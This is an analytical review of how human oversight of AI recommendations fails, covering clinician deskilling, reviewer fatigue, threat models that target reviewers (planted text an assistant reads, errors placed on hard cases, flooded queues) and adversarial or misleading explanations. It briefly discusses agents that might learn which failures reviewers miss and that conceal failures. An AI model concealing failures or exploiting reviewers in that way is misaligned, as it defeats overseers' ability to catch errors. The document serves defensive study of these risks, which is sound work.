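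A later trial in Norway found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 29.7% before AI and 30.0% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A modest decline in this group is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

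Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors no longer have AI. Their measure would also miss a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm.

An effect that fades so easily is more like a habit than a lost ability. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

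A doctor who has stopped searching because the software searches for her will miss whatever the software misses, however skilled she still is. Losing the habit of searching can therefore weaken a human safeguard almost as much as losing the ability, though the habit should be much easier to recover.

### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps of their argument rest on data and others on reasoning.

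Mitchell and colleagues observe that people who delegate work to AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task. They cite studies that found weaker skills and less critical thinking among people who use AI, including early brain-recording evidence from people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to supervise it, but they point out that the person who uses an agent usually also oversees it. That is true of a programmer with a coding agent, but less so of a safety officer who audits other people's decisions.

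They also argue that reviewers replace careful checks with shortcuts. In the research they cite, users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings describe real behaviour and are consistent with Dissanayake's participants missing silent defects. They do not show that these users and developers took fewer shortcuts before they started working with AI.

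The last step is a feedback loop, which the paper labels "potential". Developers often train systems on signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, confident summaries, which make careful review less likely. An agent might even learn which kinds of failure reviewers tend to overlook and limit its own failures to those. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, but none of the work they describe measured the whole loop.

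The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. To find out whether people do adapt, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers over months. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply to this is stronger, because an explanation helps only a reviewer who is still willing and able to examine it, and the redesigned interface described earlier made people faster and more confident but no more accurate.

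In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so it supports the direction of the argument but offers little evidence of the effect's strength. Participants may have lost some ability to judge the answers, or they may have stopped expecting errors, as people do when targets are rare.

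### What an attacker gains

A more accurate system lets fewer accidental errors through in total, even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. But that larger share helps an attacker who needs only one wrong recommendation to succeed. Based on the baggage figures, an error planted in a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 30% chance of getting past the reviewer, compared with 7% if the system were wrong half the time. The attacker only has to wait until a long run of good advice has made the reviewer less careful.

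An attacker who can submit cases, such as insurance claims or reports of suspicious activity, can also lengthen the queue. In the illustrative table, doubling the number of cases from 1,000 to 2,000 a day halves the chance that a given case gets a full check, from 14% to 7%. This works even if the extra cases are all harmless and the reviewer decides every one correctly, because they still use up her time.

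A cruder attack is to disable the AI. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that if a cyber-attack suddenly removed the software, health professionals who had grown used to it might do worse than they did before they had it. The Polish figures are the best available hint of how large the drop in performance could be, and the Norwegian ones suggest that doctors might recover from it.

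## What changes when someone chooses the errors?

Security engineers start from a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, what they know and which parts of a system they can reach. When a system recommends and a person decides, the attacker might be a fraudster who files claims, an intruder whose emails an AI assistant will read, or an employee with access to the software. An attack on the model succeeds as soon as the model's output changes, but an attack on the decision-maker succeeds only if the person's final decision goes the attacker's way.

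### What the attacker wants

An attacker's obvious aim is to get a person to accept a wrong recommendation. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) uses the example of a company's security desk, where an AI assistant summarises alerts, suggests how serious each one is and ranks them for human analysts. An intruder wants the assistant to rate the break-in as harmless and the analyst to close the case.

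An attacker may also want the analyst to reject a correct recommendation. If the assistant has recently made a few obvious mistakes, she may dismiss its next alarm even if it is real. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues tested a version of this on 225 people, who identified birds in photographs with an AI model's help. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model named the wrong bird. For some participants they picked the five at random, and for others they picked birds that people tend to be sure about. The model then identified all of the last ten birds correctly.

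Participants who had seen the model fail on birds they were sure about agreed with it less often on those last ten (p = 0.031). The effect was small, as error placement accounted for about 2% of the variation between people. The difference in stated trust was borderline (p = 0.07). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often participants switched to the model's answer after first giving a different one. Every group saw five errors, so the experiment compares error placements and can't show how much damage the errors did overall.

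The result suggests that an attacker who wants people to accept wrong advice should put the errors where people are unsure, while one who wants people to reject good advice later should put the errors where people will notice them.

The third aim is to steer what the person looks at. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an attacker who can influence what people see, when they see it and how it is framed may succeed without defeating any technical control. At the security desk, pushing the real alert to the bottom of the list may be enough. If the analyst never opens it, the case won't appear in any statistic about how often she follows bad advice.

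### Where the attacker can reach the decision

A test of model accuracy counts how many cases with known answers the model gets right. It can miss an attack at any of the six points in this table, and it does not examine the last three at all.

| What the attacker changes | Example at the security desk | Would an accuracy test reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input data | Misleading text on a web page that the assistant reads | Only if the test cases include similar text |
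| Model | Tampering with the training data or the finished model | Yes if the damage is widespread, but probably not if it affects a few chosen cases |
| Recommendation | "Serious" becomes "minor" between the model and the screen | Only if the test checks what appears on the screen |
| Explanation | Reasons that make a rating look better founded than it is | No |
| Order of the queue | The real break-in sits below hundreds of minor alerts | No, unless the test also scores the ranking |
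| Workload | A flood of harmless alerts on the night of the break-in | No |

An attacker can influence people's decisions by manipulating an AI's explanations, without changing its accuracy. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin changed only the explanations, not the model's predictions. People's decisions became less fair, and they generally noticed nothing odd.

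Few attackers can reach all six points. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that a claimed attack must be possible for the attacker in question. Someone who has broken into the company's model store can change the model, but an outsider who can only send emails can't. The outsider can still write text that the assistant reads, and can send a lot of it. Sending emails is an ordinary use of the system, so the outsider doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

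### The same errors in different places

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and makes a wrong recommendation on 500 of them, making it 95% accurate. Its reviewers accept 15% of the wrong recommendations on easy cases and 90% on hard ones. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If the errors are accidental, 80% of them might fall on easy cases, but an attacker would place all of them on hard cases.

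| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Bad decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental errors | 400 | 100 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 30% |
| Errors placed by an attacker | 0 | 500 | 0 + 450 = 450 | 90% |

The model is 95% accurate in both rows and the reviewers behave in exactly the same way, yet there are three times as many bad decisions. In general, if the system makes E errors and a share h of them fall on hard cases, the number of bad decisions is

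E × [0.15 × (1 − h) + 0.90 × h].

An accuracy test measures E. The attacker changes h, which can move the result anywhere between 75 and 450.

Real attackers will seldom have this much control, since they would have to correct the model's 400 accidental errors on easy cases to keep its accuracy the same. A more realistic attacker adds 50 errors on hard cases and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy then drops from 95% to 94.5%, which a spot check of 1,000 random cases could easily miss, because chance alone moves the result by about 0.7 points. Bad decisions rise by 30%, from 150 to 195. An attacker who needs only one bad decision, such as the approval of a fraudulent claim, has a 90% chance of getting it if the claim is a hard case.

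The calculation also holds the acceptance rates fixed. Reviewers who learned that the system kept failing on hard cases would presumably check those cases more carefully, but hard cases are where they are least likely to notice failures. An attacker may also be able to choose the reviewer. Inexperienced radiologists did much worse than very experienced ones when the suggested category was wrong, so an attacker who knew the work schedule could target scans that inexperienced radiologists would read.

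A hospital that reports "our doctors override 70% of the system's errors" has measured how its doctors cope with the errors that happened to occur. The figure would have been different with another mix of cases, even with the same doctors and software. An average override rate is useful for estimating accidental harm, but to measure security, the hospital needs the override rate on the cases an attacker would pick.

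### Can an attacker predict what people will get wrong?

All this assumes the attacker can tell a hard case from an easy one. This took little effort for bird photographs. Before their main experiment, Lu and colleagues asked 179 people to name 20 birds each without help. They treated a photograph as easy if most people gave the same answer, and trained a model to predict which photographs would be easy. The model was right for 87% of new photographs, compared with about half for guessing. A similar study of mammograms would need radiologists, who are harder to recruit than online volunteers, but an insider might already have records of radiologists' past decisions.

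In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) automated the search for people's weak points. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards a chosen result. Training against the network gave the adversary far more attempts than any group of volunteers would have had time for. They then tested the adversary on new people.

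In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

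Simulations showed that the adversary did this by putting rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. An auditor who counted the rewards would have found the same number on each square. Counting the 500 errors in the illustrative system would also reveal nothing wrong, because the total is unchanged.

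The second task is closer to a reviewer's job. People saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press a key for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how any individual was responding. It spread the rare shapes across the task, with more towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7 with the adversary's. The increase is modest, but the number of rare shapes was the same and everything people needed to answer correctly was on the screen.

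The third task was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. When the researchers trained it to make as much money as possible, it repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then kept much more. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A version trained to equalise the two players' earnings left a smaller gap than random repayment did, so the technique can also be used for good.

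None of these tasks involved advice from an AI system. The participants were online workers who received 40 cents plus small bonuses, and in the first task their only information was the rewards that the adversary controlled. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how far an attacker could sway a radiologist who has the scan in front of her. The experiments do show that software can learn to exploit patterns in human choices from records of ordinary behaviour, without being told the patterns in advance.

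The adversary was more effective when trained on records of human decisions. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on human data and another against a standard learning algorithm, then ran both against the same simulated people. The simulated people chose the target square 76.4% of the time against the first adversary and 58.1% against the second. An organisation's records of its reviewers' past decisions are therefore worth protecting, since an attacker could train on them.

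### Fooling the model is only half the attack

The human check can also make an attack less dangerous than a test of the model alone suggests, and Fan and colleagues argue that an analysis that ignores this check will overstate the damage. In their example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the software in a partly automated car reads it as a speed limit. The driver may never look at the sign, but she may notice that the car is speeding up at a junction and brake.

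In the illustrative system, a test of the model alone would show 500 failures, of which only 150 become bad decisions when the errors are accidental. If a clumsy attacker put all 500 on easy cases, reviewers would accept 75, and the test would overstate the harm almost sevenfold. Even in the worst case, reviewers would catch 50. A security team that used only the model-level figure might spend its money defending against a dramatic attack that any reviewer would notice.

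Clumsy attacks may also defeat themselves. Fan and colleagues point out that people who see a system fail tend to stop relying on it, so further false recommendations have little influence on them. This loss of trust hinders an attacker who wants people to accept wrong advice, but it is the goal of an attacker who wants them to ignore good advice. It also offers no protection when nobody notices the attack or when the attacker needs to succeed only once.

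Testing the model alone can overstate the risk from attacks that people would catch, and it can miss attacks that work through the explanation shown to reviewers, their queue or their workload. Organisations can't correct for this by lowering the measured risk by a fixed amount to account for human review, because the effect of review depends on which cases the attacker picks.

### How much research covers the person?

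Very little research on attacks against AI models looks at the people who use them. Fan and colleagues examined Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They found that nine of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025, about 0.1%, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four of the nine were about trust, three about ethical and social questions, and two about how people perceive altered inputs. None fell into the categories for effects on decision-making or for humans in the loop.

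The method was rough. The researchers first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 15 keywords, such as "human", "trust", "behavior" and "confidence". Machine learning papers constantly use "behavior" and "confidence" to describe models, which may be why 5,719 papers, over 60% of the list, passed this step. They then used software to score how similar in meaning each abstract was to short descriptions of six topics, set the cut-off at 0.4, and checked the results by hand. A different cut-off or different descriptions could have given a different number.

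The count probably misses some relevant work. A paper can report an experiment on people but barely mention it in the abstract, and Carlini's list may not include studies from psychology or interface design. Fan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on altered images that influenced people as well as machines, but their count has no paper on human perception for that year, though the list may include an earlier version under another year. The categories also overlap. The bird experiment by Lu and colleagues concerns both trust and decisions, so the zero for decision-making may partly reflect how Fan and colleagues sorted the papers.

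The count is therefore better read as "very few" than as exactly nine. Even if the filter missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, there would be about 90 in total, still less than 1% of the list.

### Should a penetration test include the analyst?

In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to attack its own systems to find out what a real attacker could do. Testers traditionally succeed by breaking in, for example to obtain a password, read a protected file or take over a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this definition of success is too narrow for systems that use AI. They would also count a test as successful if the testers make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose, including when the AI misleads the person who makes the decision.

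Allahbakhsh and colleagues would start their test of the security desk with a written objective that nobody downgrades or closes a serious incident without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The testers play an outsider with no login. They first run a known serious alert through the assistant to check that it recommends escalation. Then they plant misleading text where the assistant will read it, perhaps in a web page or an email header, and run the alert again. Because the assistant's output can vary between runs, they repeat this many times and report how often the planted text works. Where people are part of the process, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the report to record how the AI's output affected their judgement.

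The paper argues for its proposal with a worked example but does not test it on a real system. The example also falls short of the paper's own principle. It counts the test as a success if the assistant recommends closing the case or leaves key evidence out of its summary, before any analyst has responded, so it measures only the model's output. An analyst might still look at the original log, see the intruder's commands and escalate the case, and the paper notes that later checks can neutralise a faulty output.

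A fuller test would put the manipulated alerts into a working queue and count how many the analysts wrongly close. The testers would need to choose cases as an attacker would, since a random sample would again measure only average performance. They would also need a fair number of cases. If analysts correctly handled all of 20 hard cases, their true failure rate on such cases could still plausibly be as high as 14%, or about one successful break-in for every seven attempts.

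## Can the wording of an explanation make people trust a wrong answer?

Many AI systems give reasons for their recommendations. At the security desk, an assistant that rates an alert as minor may explain why in a few sentences, and a busy analyst may read those instead of the log. An attacker who can change only the explanation could influence her decision without touching the rating, the model or the evidence. An adversarial explanation is one an attacker has worded to make people trust a wrong answer.

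Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested such explanations on 205 people in *When AI Persuades*. One of their sample questions asks what keeps food out of the larynx, or voice box, during swallowing. The AI's answer is the upward movement of the epiglottis, a flap above the larynx that actually folds down. But the explanation includes sympathy for readers who find biology overwhelming, a comparison of the epiglottis to a smart lid, and a citation of a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN. A reader who half remembers that the epiglottis is involved in swallowing could easily miss the word "upward".

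The attacker in this study can change how the explanation presents the AI's answer, but not the question or the answer itself. Fan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this by editing the template that sets the style of explanations in a hospital's software, retraining the model on tampered examples, or rewriting the text on its way from the model to the screen. The attacker can then exploit only mistakes that the model makes anyway, and would need a second attack to choose the mistake.

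### What the researchers varied

Fan and colleagues describe an explanation by four features, each of which an attacker could set separately.

| Feature | Options in the study |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | A what-if case, the factors that mattered most, an analogy, step-by-step logic, a statement of uncertainty, a new way of framing the question, or a bare assertion |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or a general appeal to what the model has learned |
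| Tone | Flattering, empathetic or neutral |
| Format | Highlighting, tables and emoji, or plain text |

This makes 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations. The swallowing example combines an analogy, a citation, an empathetic tone and emoji. For each question, the researchers told the language model Llama-3.3-70B which answer to defend and which combination to use. They instructed it to persuade the reader and not to check whether the answer was right. Smaller models then checked that each explanation had the intended features and estimated how convincing an ordinary person would find it. The researchers discarded the least convincing ones, as a real attacker presumably would.

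The questions covered six subject areas, from medicine to history, and came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions used to test AI models.

### The trust miscalibration gap

To measure the success of an attack, the study uses the *trust miscalibration gap*, which is the mean trust under the adversarial explanation minus the mean trust under the benign one:

ΔT = (mean trust, adversarial) − (mean trust, benign)

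Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. In biology, medicine and health, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The mean rating was 5.10 for adversarial explanations, which defended wrong answers, and 4.76 for benign explanations, which defended right answers.

A gap of zero means people trusted right and wrong answers equally, which would already be a good result for an attacker. A large negative gap means they trusted the wrong answers much less, as they should. The gap doesn't show how much people trusted the answers overall. It would also be zero if everyone gave every answer a 2, although nobody would then be relying on the AI.

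### What 205 people trusted

The participants came from a US university and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw 40 questions in random order, with the AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right on 10 questions and wrong on 30. After each rating, participants gave a reason for it, which could be the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, their general attitude to AI, or something else.

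| Ratings compared | Wrong answer, adversarial explanation | Right answer, benign explanation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| All reasons, compared by current task | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
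| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row, where people who said they had relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. These people gave about 65% of the ratings in both conditions. The researchers conclude that a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation can keep nearly all the trust that a correct answer would receive.

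The third row includes every rating, whatever reason the participant gave. It comes from an analysis of whether the current question and the previous one were adversarial. The gap in this row is six times as large, at 0.37 points, and statistically significant, so on average people did notice something.

The 0.37-point difference is small, however, compared with how widely individual ratings varied. If the ratings followed a normal curve with the spread seen in the study, a randomly chosen right answer would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An organisation could not use trust ratings like these to detect wrong answers. Although three quarters of the answers were wrong, participants' average trust fell only from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end.

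Question difficulty mattered far more than the overall average suggests. People trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. This supports the earlier assumption that an attacker should put errors on hard cases. However, the difficulty labels came from GPT-4o, another AI model, and may differ from a person's judgment.

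The differences between subjects are harder to explain. People were best at marking down wrong answers in politics and history, perhaps because they knew more about those subjects than about medicine. That would fit the second row of the table, where people who relied on their own knowledge marked wrong answers down sharply. Fan and colleagues suggest that adversarial explanations work best in fact-driven subjects, where they can sound authoritative, and worst where readers must follow an argument, but politics and history also involve many facts.

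### Why the near-equal scores may mislead

The figures in the top row are nearly equal partly because of which ratings they include. Participants gave their reason after reading the explanation and rating their trust. Those who recognised a wrong answer were more likely to say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude their low ratings from the top row.

Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer. Twenty know it is wrong, rate it 1 and say they relied on their own knowledge. The other 80 find the explanation convincing and rate it 5. If a right answer also gets a 5, there is no gap among those who relied on the explanation, even though a fifth of the people caught the error. Across all 100 people, the wrong answer averages 4.2, which is 0.8 below the right one. The effect in the study was smaller but went in the same direction, so −0.37 is a better summary of the study than −0.06.

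A more serious problem is that the study doesn't show how much the wording contributed. To judge the risk from an attacker who changes only the explanation, we need to know whether people trust a wrong answer more when the wording is persuasive than when it is plain. The study's main comparison is between wrong answers and right ones, so the answer changes along with its explanation. Fan and colleagues define the benign explanation as one without any framing strategy, but they also write that both conditions used the same template. Either way, the comparison shows how well people told wrong answers from right ones when each came with an explanation.

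People might have trusted many of the wrong answers without any explanation. Question writers make the wrong options in multiple-choice questions tempting, and "upward movement of the epiglottis" is plausible because the epiglottis does protect the airway. To separate the effect of the explanations from the appeal of the answers themselves, the researchers would need a group that saw the same wrong answers without explanations.

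The comparisons between styles come closer to isolating the effect of wording. In nearly every subject, citations and statistics earned more trust than a general appeal to what the model had learned. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations are most persuasive when they resemble expert communication. The combination with the largest gap, +0.91, used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis.

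The ranking of individual combinations is less reliable. Six of the ten most persuasive combinations had a neutral tone, but so did at least five of the ten least persuasive. All ten of the least persuasive used equations and proofs, as did five of the ten most persuasive. Equations appeared only with questions on mathematics and logic, so the 42 combinations that used them shared at most 826 ratings of wrong answers and 162 of right ones, or about 20 and four each on average. With so few ratings, a combination could rank at either end of the list by chance.

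### Who is vulnerable depends on the measure

The paper names younger people, less educated people and people who already trust AI as the most vulnerable. But the gap, meaning trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones, can be a poor guide to who is easier to fool. People with a high school education and people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers almost equally, with means of 4.37 and 4.38. The gap was wider for those with a master's degree (−0.59 against −0.26) because they trusted right answers more (4.97 against 4.63).

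Education made almost no difference to how much people trusted wrong answers, which is what matters to an attacker who wants people to accept one. Education may still be useful, because people with more of it were less likely to distrust good advice.

Age shows no clear pattern either. Participants aged 18 to 24 had the smallest gap (−0.14), but those aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers the most (4.75). People over 65 had the largest gap (−1.07), but there were only five of them.

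People who strongly trusted AI beforehand had the largest gap of any trust group, at −1.17, so by the study's own measure they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues call them vulnerable because they still gave wrong answers a fairly high trust rating of 4.61. The level of trust may be the more useful measure, but the paper can't use the gap to identify vulnerable people in one case and the level of trust in another. This group also had only about five members.

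### Trust is not a decision

Participants in the experiment rated how much they trusted the AI-generated *explanation*, but the paper treats this rating as willingness to rely on the *answer*. A reader might find an argument reasonable and still pick another option, or choose the AI's answer despite a poor explanation. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, and even a rating of trust in the answer would not establish what people do, as the students in the flight simulator showed.

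The participants had no professional training in the subjects and little at stake. Fan and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, where people may face time pressure and richer displays. But professionals also know more about their subject, and knowledge helped people most in this study. A doctor would probably do better on the swallowing question than a student on Mechanical Turk. She might do no better on a case at the limit of her expertise, and an attacker would prefer to target such cases.

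The experiment also discouraged people from checking. Participants who left the survey page saw a warning not to, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. This is a sensible way to keep online workers attentive, but it also deterred anyone who wanted to look up the physiology textbook. Reviewers at work can often open the source, so the study is best read as a test of people who have only the AI's text and their own memory. Many reviewers with long queues are effectively in that position.

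### Explanations that hide the real reason

An explanation can mislead people even when it accurately predicts what a model will do. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that labels defendants as risky or safe to release on bail, using rules that explicitly included race and gender. They then produced an explanation that mentioned neither and instead featured acceptable factors, such as prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

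The usual test of such an explanation is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same result as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because one factor can stand in for another. Suppose a classifier labels everyone in a certain ethnic group as risky, and in the data everyone in that group, and nobody else, lives in the north of the city. An explanation that the classifier labels northerners as risky would match every prediction, so someone who checked only fidelity would not discover that the classifier uses ethnicity.

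The researchers automated the search for misleading explanations by adapting an existing program that writes simple if-then rules to imitate a model. They banned race and gender from the rules and rewarded the program for including factors that users expect to see. An organisation could do the same to hide a product's bias from its customers.

Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the real rules. The ratio is large partly because so few people would trust a bail system that openly uses race. If it compares the shares of experts who trusted the classifier, at most about 10% trusted it after seeing the real rules, since 9.8 times any larger share would exceed 100%.

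These experts were judging a whole system, as an official might before buying one, rather than reviewing individual recommendations. The attack could therefore succeed before reviewers receive their first case, and those reviewers might never see the rules.

### Changing decisions through the explanation alone

Li and Yin addressed two of the weaknesses in the later trust study by recording people's decisions and by changing the explanations while keeping the AI's recommendations the same. The four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic.

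The explanations were scores that showed how strongly each piece of information, such as age or education, counted for or against the recommendation. Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict what a person would decide from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then adjusted the scores step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They did not need access to the AI model that made the recommendations.

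They also required that the sum of the scores still support the recommendation, so that the display would not contradict itself. An attacker can still change the scores considerably within this limit. Suppose the AI recommends "high income" and shows education at +0.4, working hours at +0.3 and age at −0.1, for a total of +0.6. An attacker could lower the first two scores to +0.1 each. The total is still positive, at +0.1, but the case for a high income now looks weak, and a person may reject the recommendation.

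In the income task, the manipulated scores were designed to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners, whatever the facts. In the reoffending task, they were designed to make people predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin compared 310 new participants who saw manipulated scores with others who saw scores from two standard explanation methods. With the manipulated scores, false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they will not, were more unequal between the groups in both tasks (p < 0.05). In the political bias task, false negatives were more unequal (p < 0.01). For toxic texts, the evidence was borderline.

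Participants rated the manipulated scores about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. A company that asked its staff to rate the explanations would therefore probably have missed the attack.

When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards decisions that were more likely to be right, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people already did well. But the adjusted scores no longer described how the AI had reached its recommendation. An explanation can therefore make people more accurate without being true, which complicates any defence that requires explanations to be faithful to the model.

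This is stronger evidence that an explanation alone can change what people do than the trust study provides. But the participants were again online workers, and the explanations were numbers rather than arguments.

### False arguments from language models

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested written explanations in a study of news headlines, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024). They distinguish an AI system that only labels a false headline as true from one that also argues for the label. They found that deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. In a 2025 paper cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), four of the same five researchers reported that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often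 than honest explanations did.

They cite earlier psychological research that found even poor explanations can affect what people believe and do. If so, an attacker may be able to mislead people with a weak argument.

A chatbot can be more persuasive than a fixed explanation because it can respond to a person's doubts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. They conclude that people are not naturally better at resisting a misleading AI than an informative one. But arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

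When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This suggests that much of its persuasiveness came from false claims, since it could still choose its tone and the structure of its argument. The swallowing explanation also depended on a false claim, attributed to a real textbook. If false claims account for most of the persuasion, a reviewer who can check the facts has a better chance of rejecting a wrong answer than one who must resist a persuasive style.

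In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers assigned people either financial or emotional decisions and distinguished beneficial persuasion from manipulation that may harm the user. They worry about AI advisers that appear to help the user while serving the commercial interests of the company behind them. They also argue that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones in such tests, because a real person's beliefs, emotions and sense of what is at stake change during the conversation. They conclude that people are susceptible to manipulation, but an adviser that can steer a whole conversation has more influence than an attacker who can edit three sentences beside a diagnosis.

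### When honest explanations help

Removing explanations would also remove their benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes unchanged.

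| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was sound. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, while a list of diagnoses can make them feel that every possibility is covered. In the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists often followed it, although in three of those cases the right one was further down.

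The numbers support only part of this conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with little or no explanation (25% to 31%).

Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right in that format and 15 in the brief one, while its top choice on the list was right in 13. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers argue that this check discards the cases where AI support made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether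 the model was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning (P = 0.016). The benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The quality of the reasoning also did not seem to determine whether the radiologists accepted a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step explanation was correct and in 94.0% if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the argument. That would be reassuring, because a misleading argument would have little effect on cases they could judge for themselves.

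Nobody wrote these explanations to deceive. When GPT-4 was wrong, its reasoning might mention a finding that the radiologist could not see on the scan, giving her a chance to catch the mistake. An attacker could keep the same step-by-step layout but remove the claim that reveals the error. Explanations are safer when they make an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the part of the scan that supports it. Fan and colleagues similarly propose that software verify every citation and number in an explanation, though they have not tested this.

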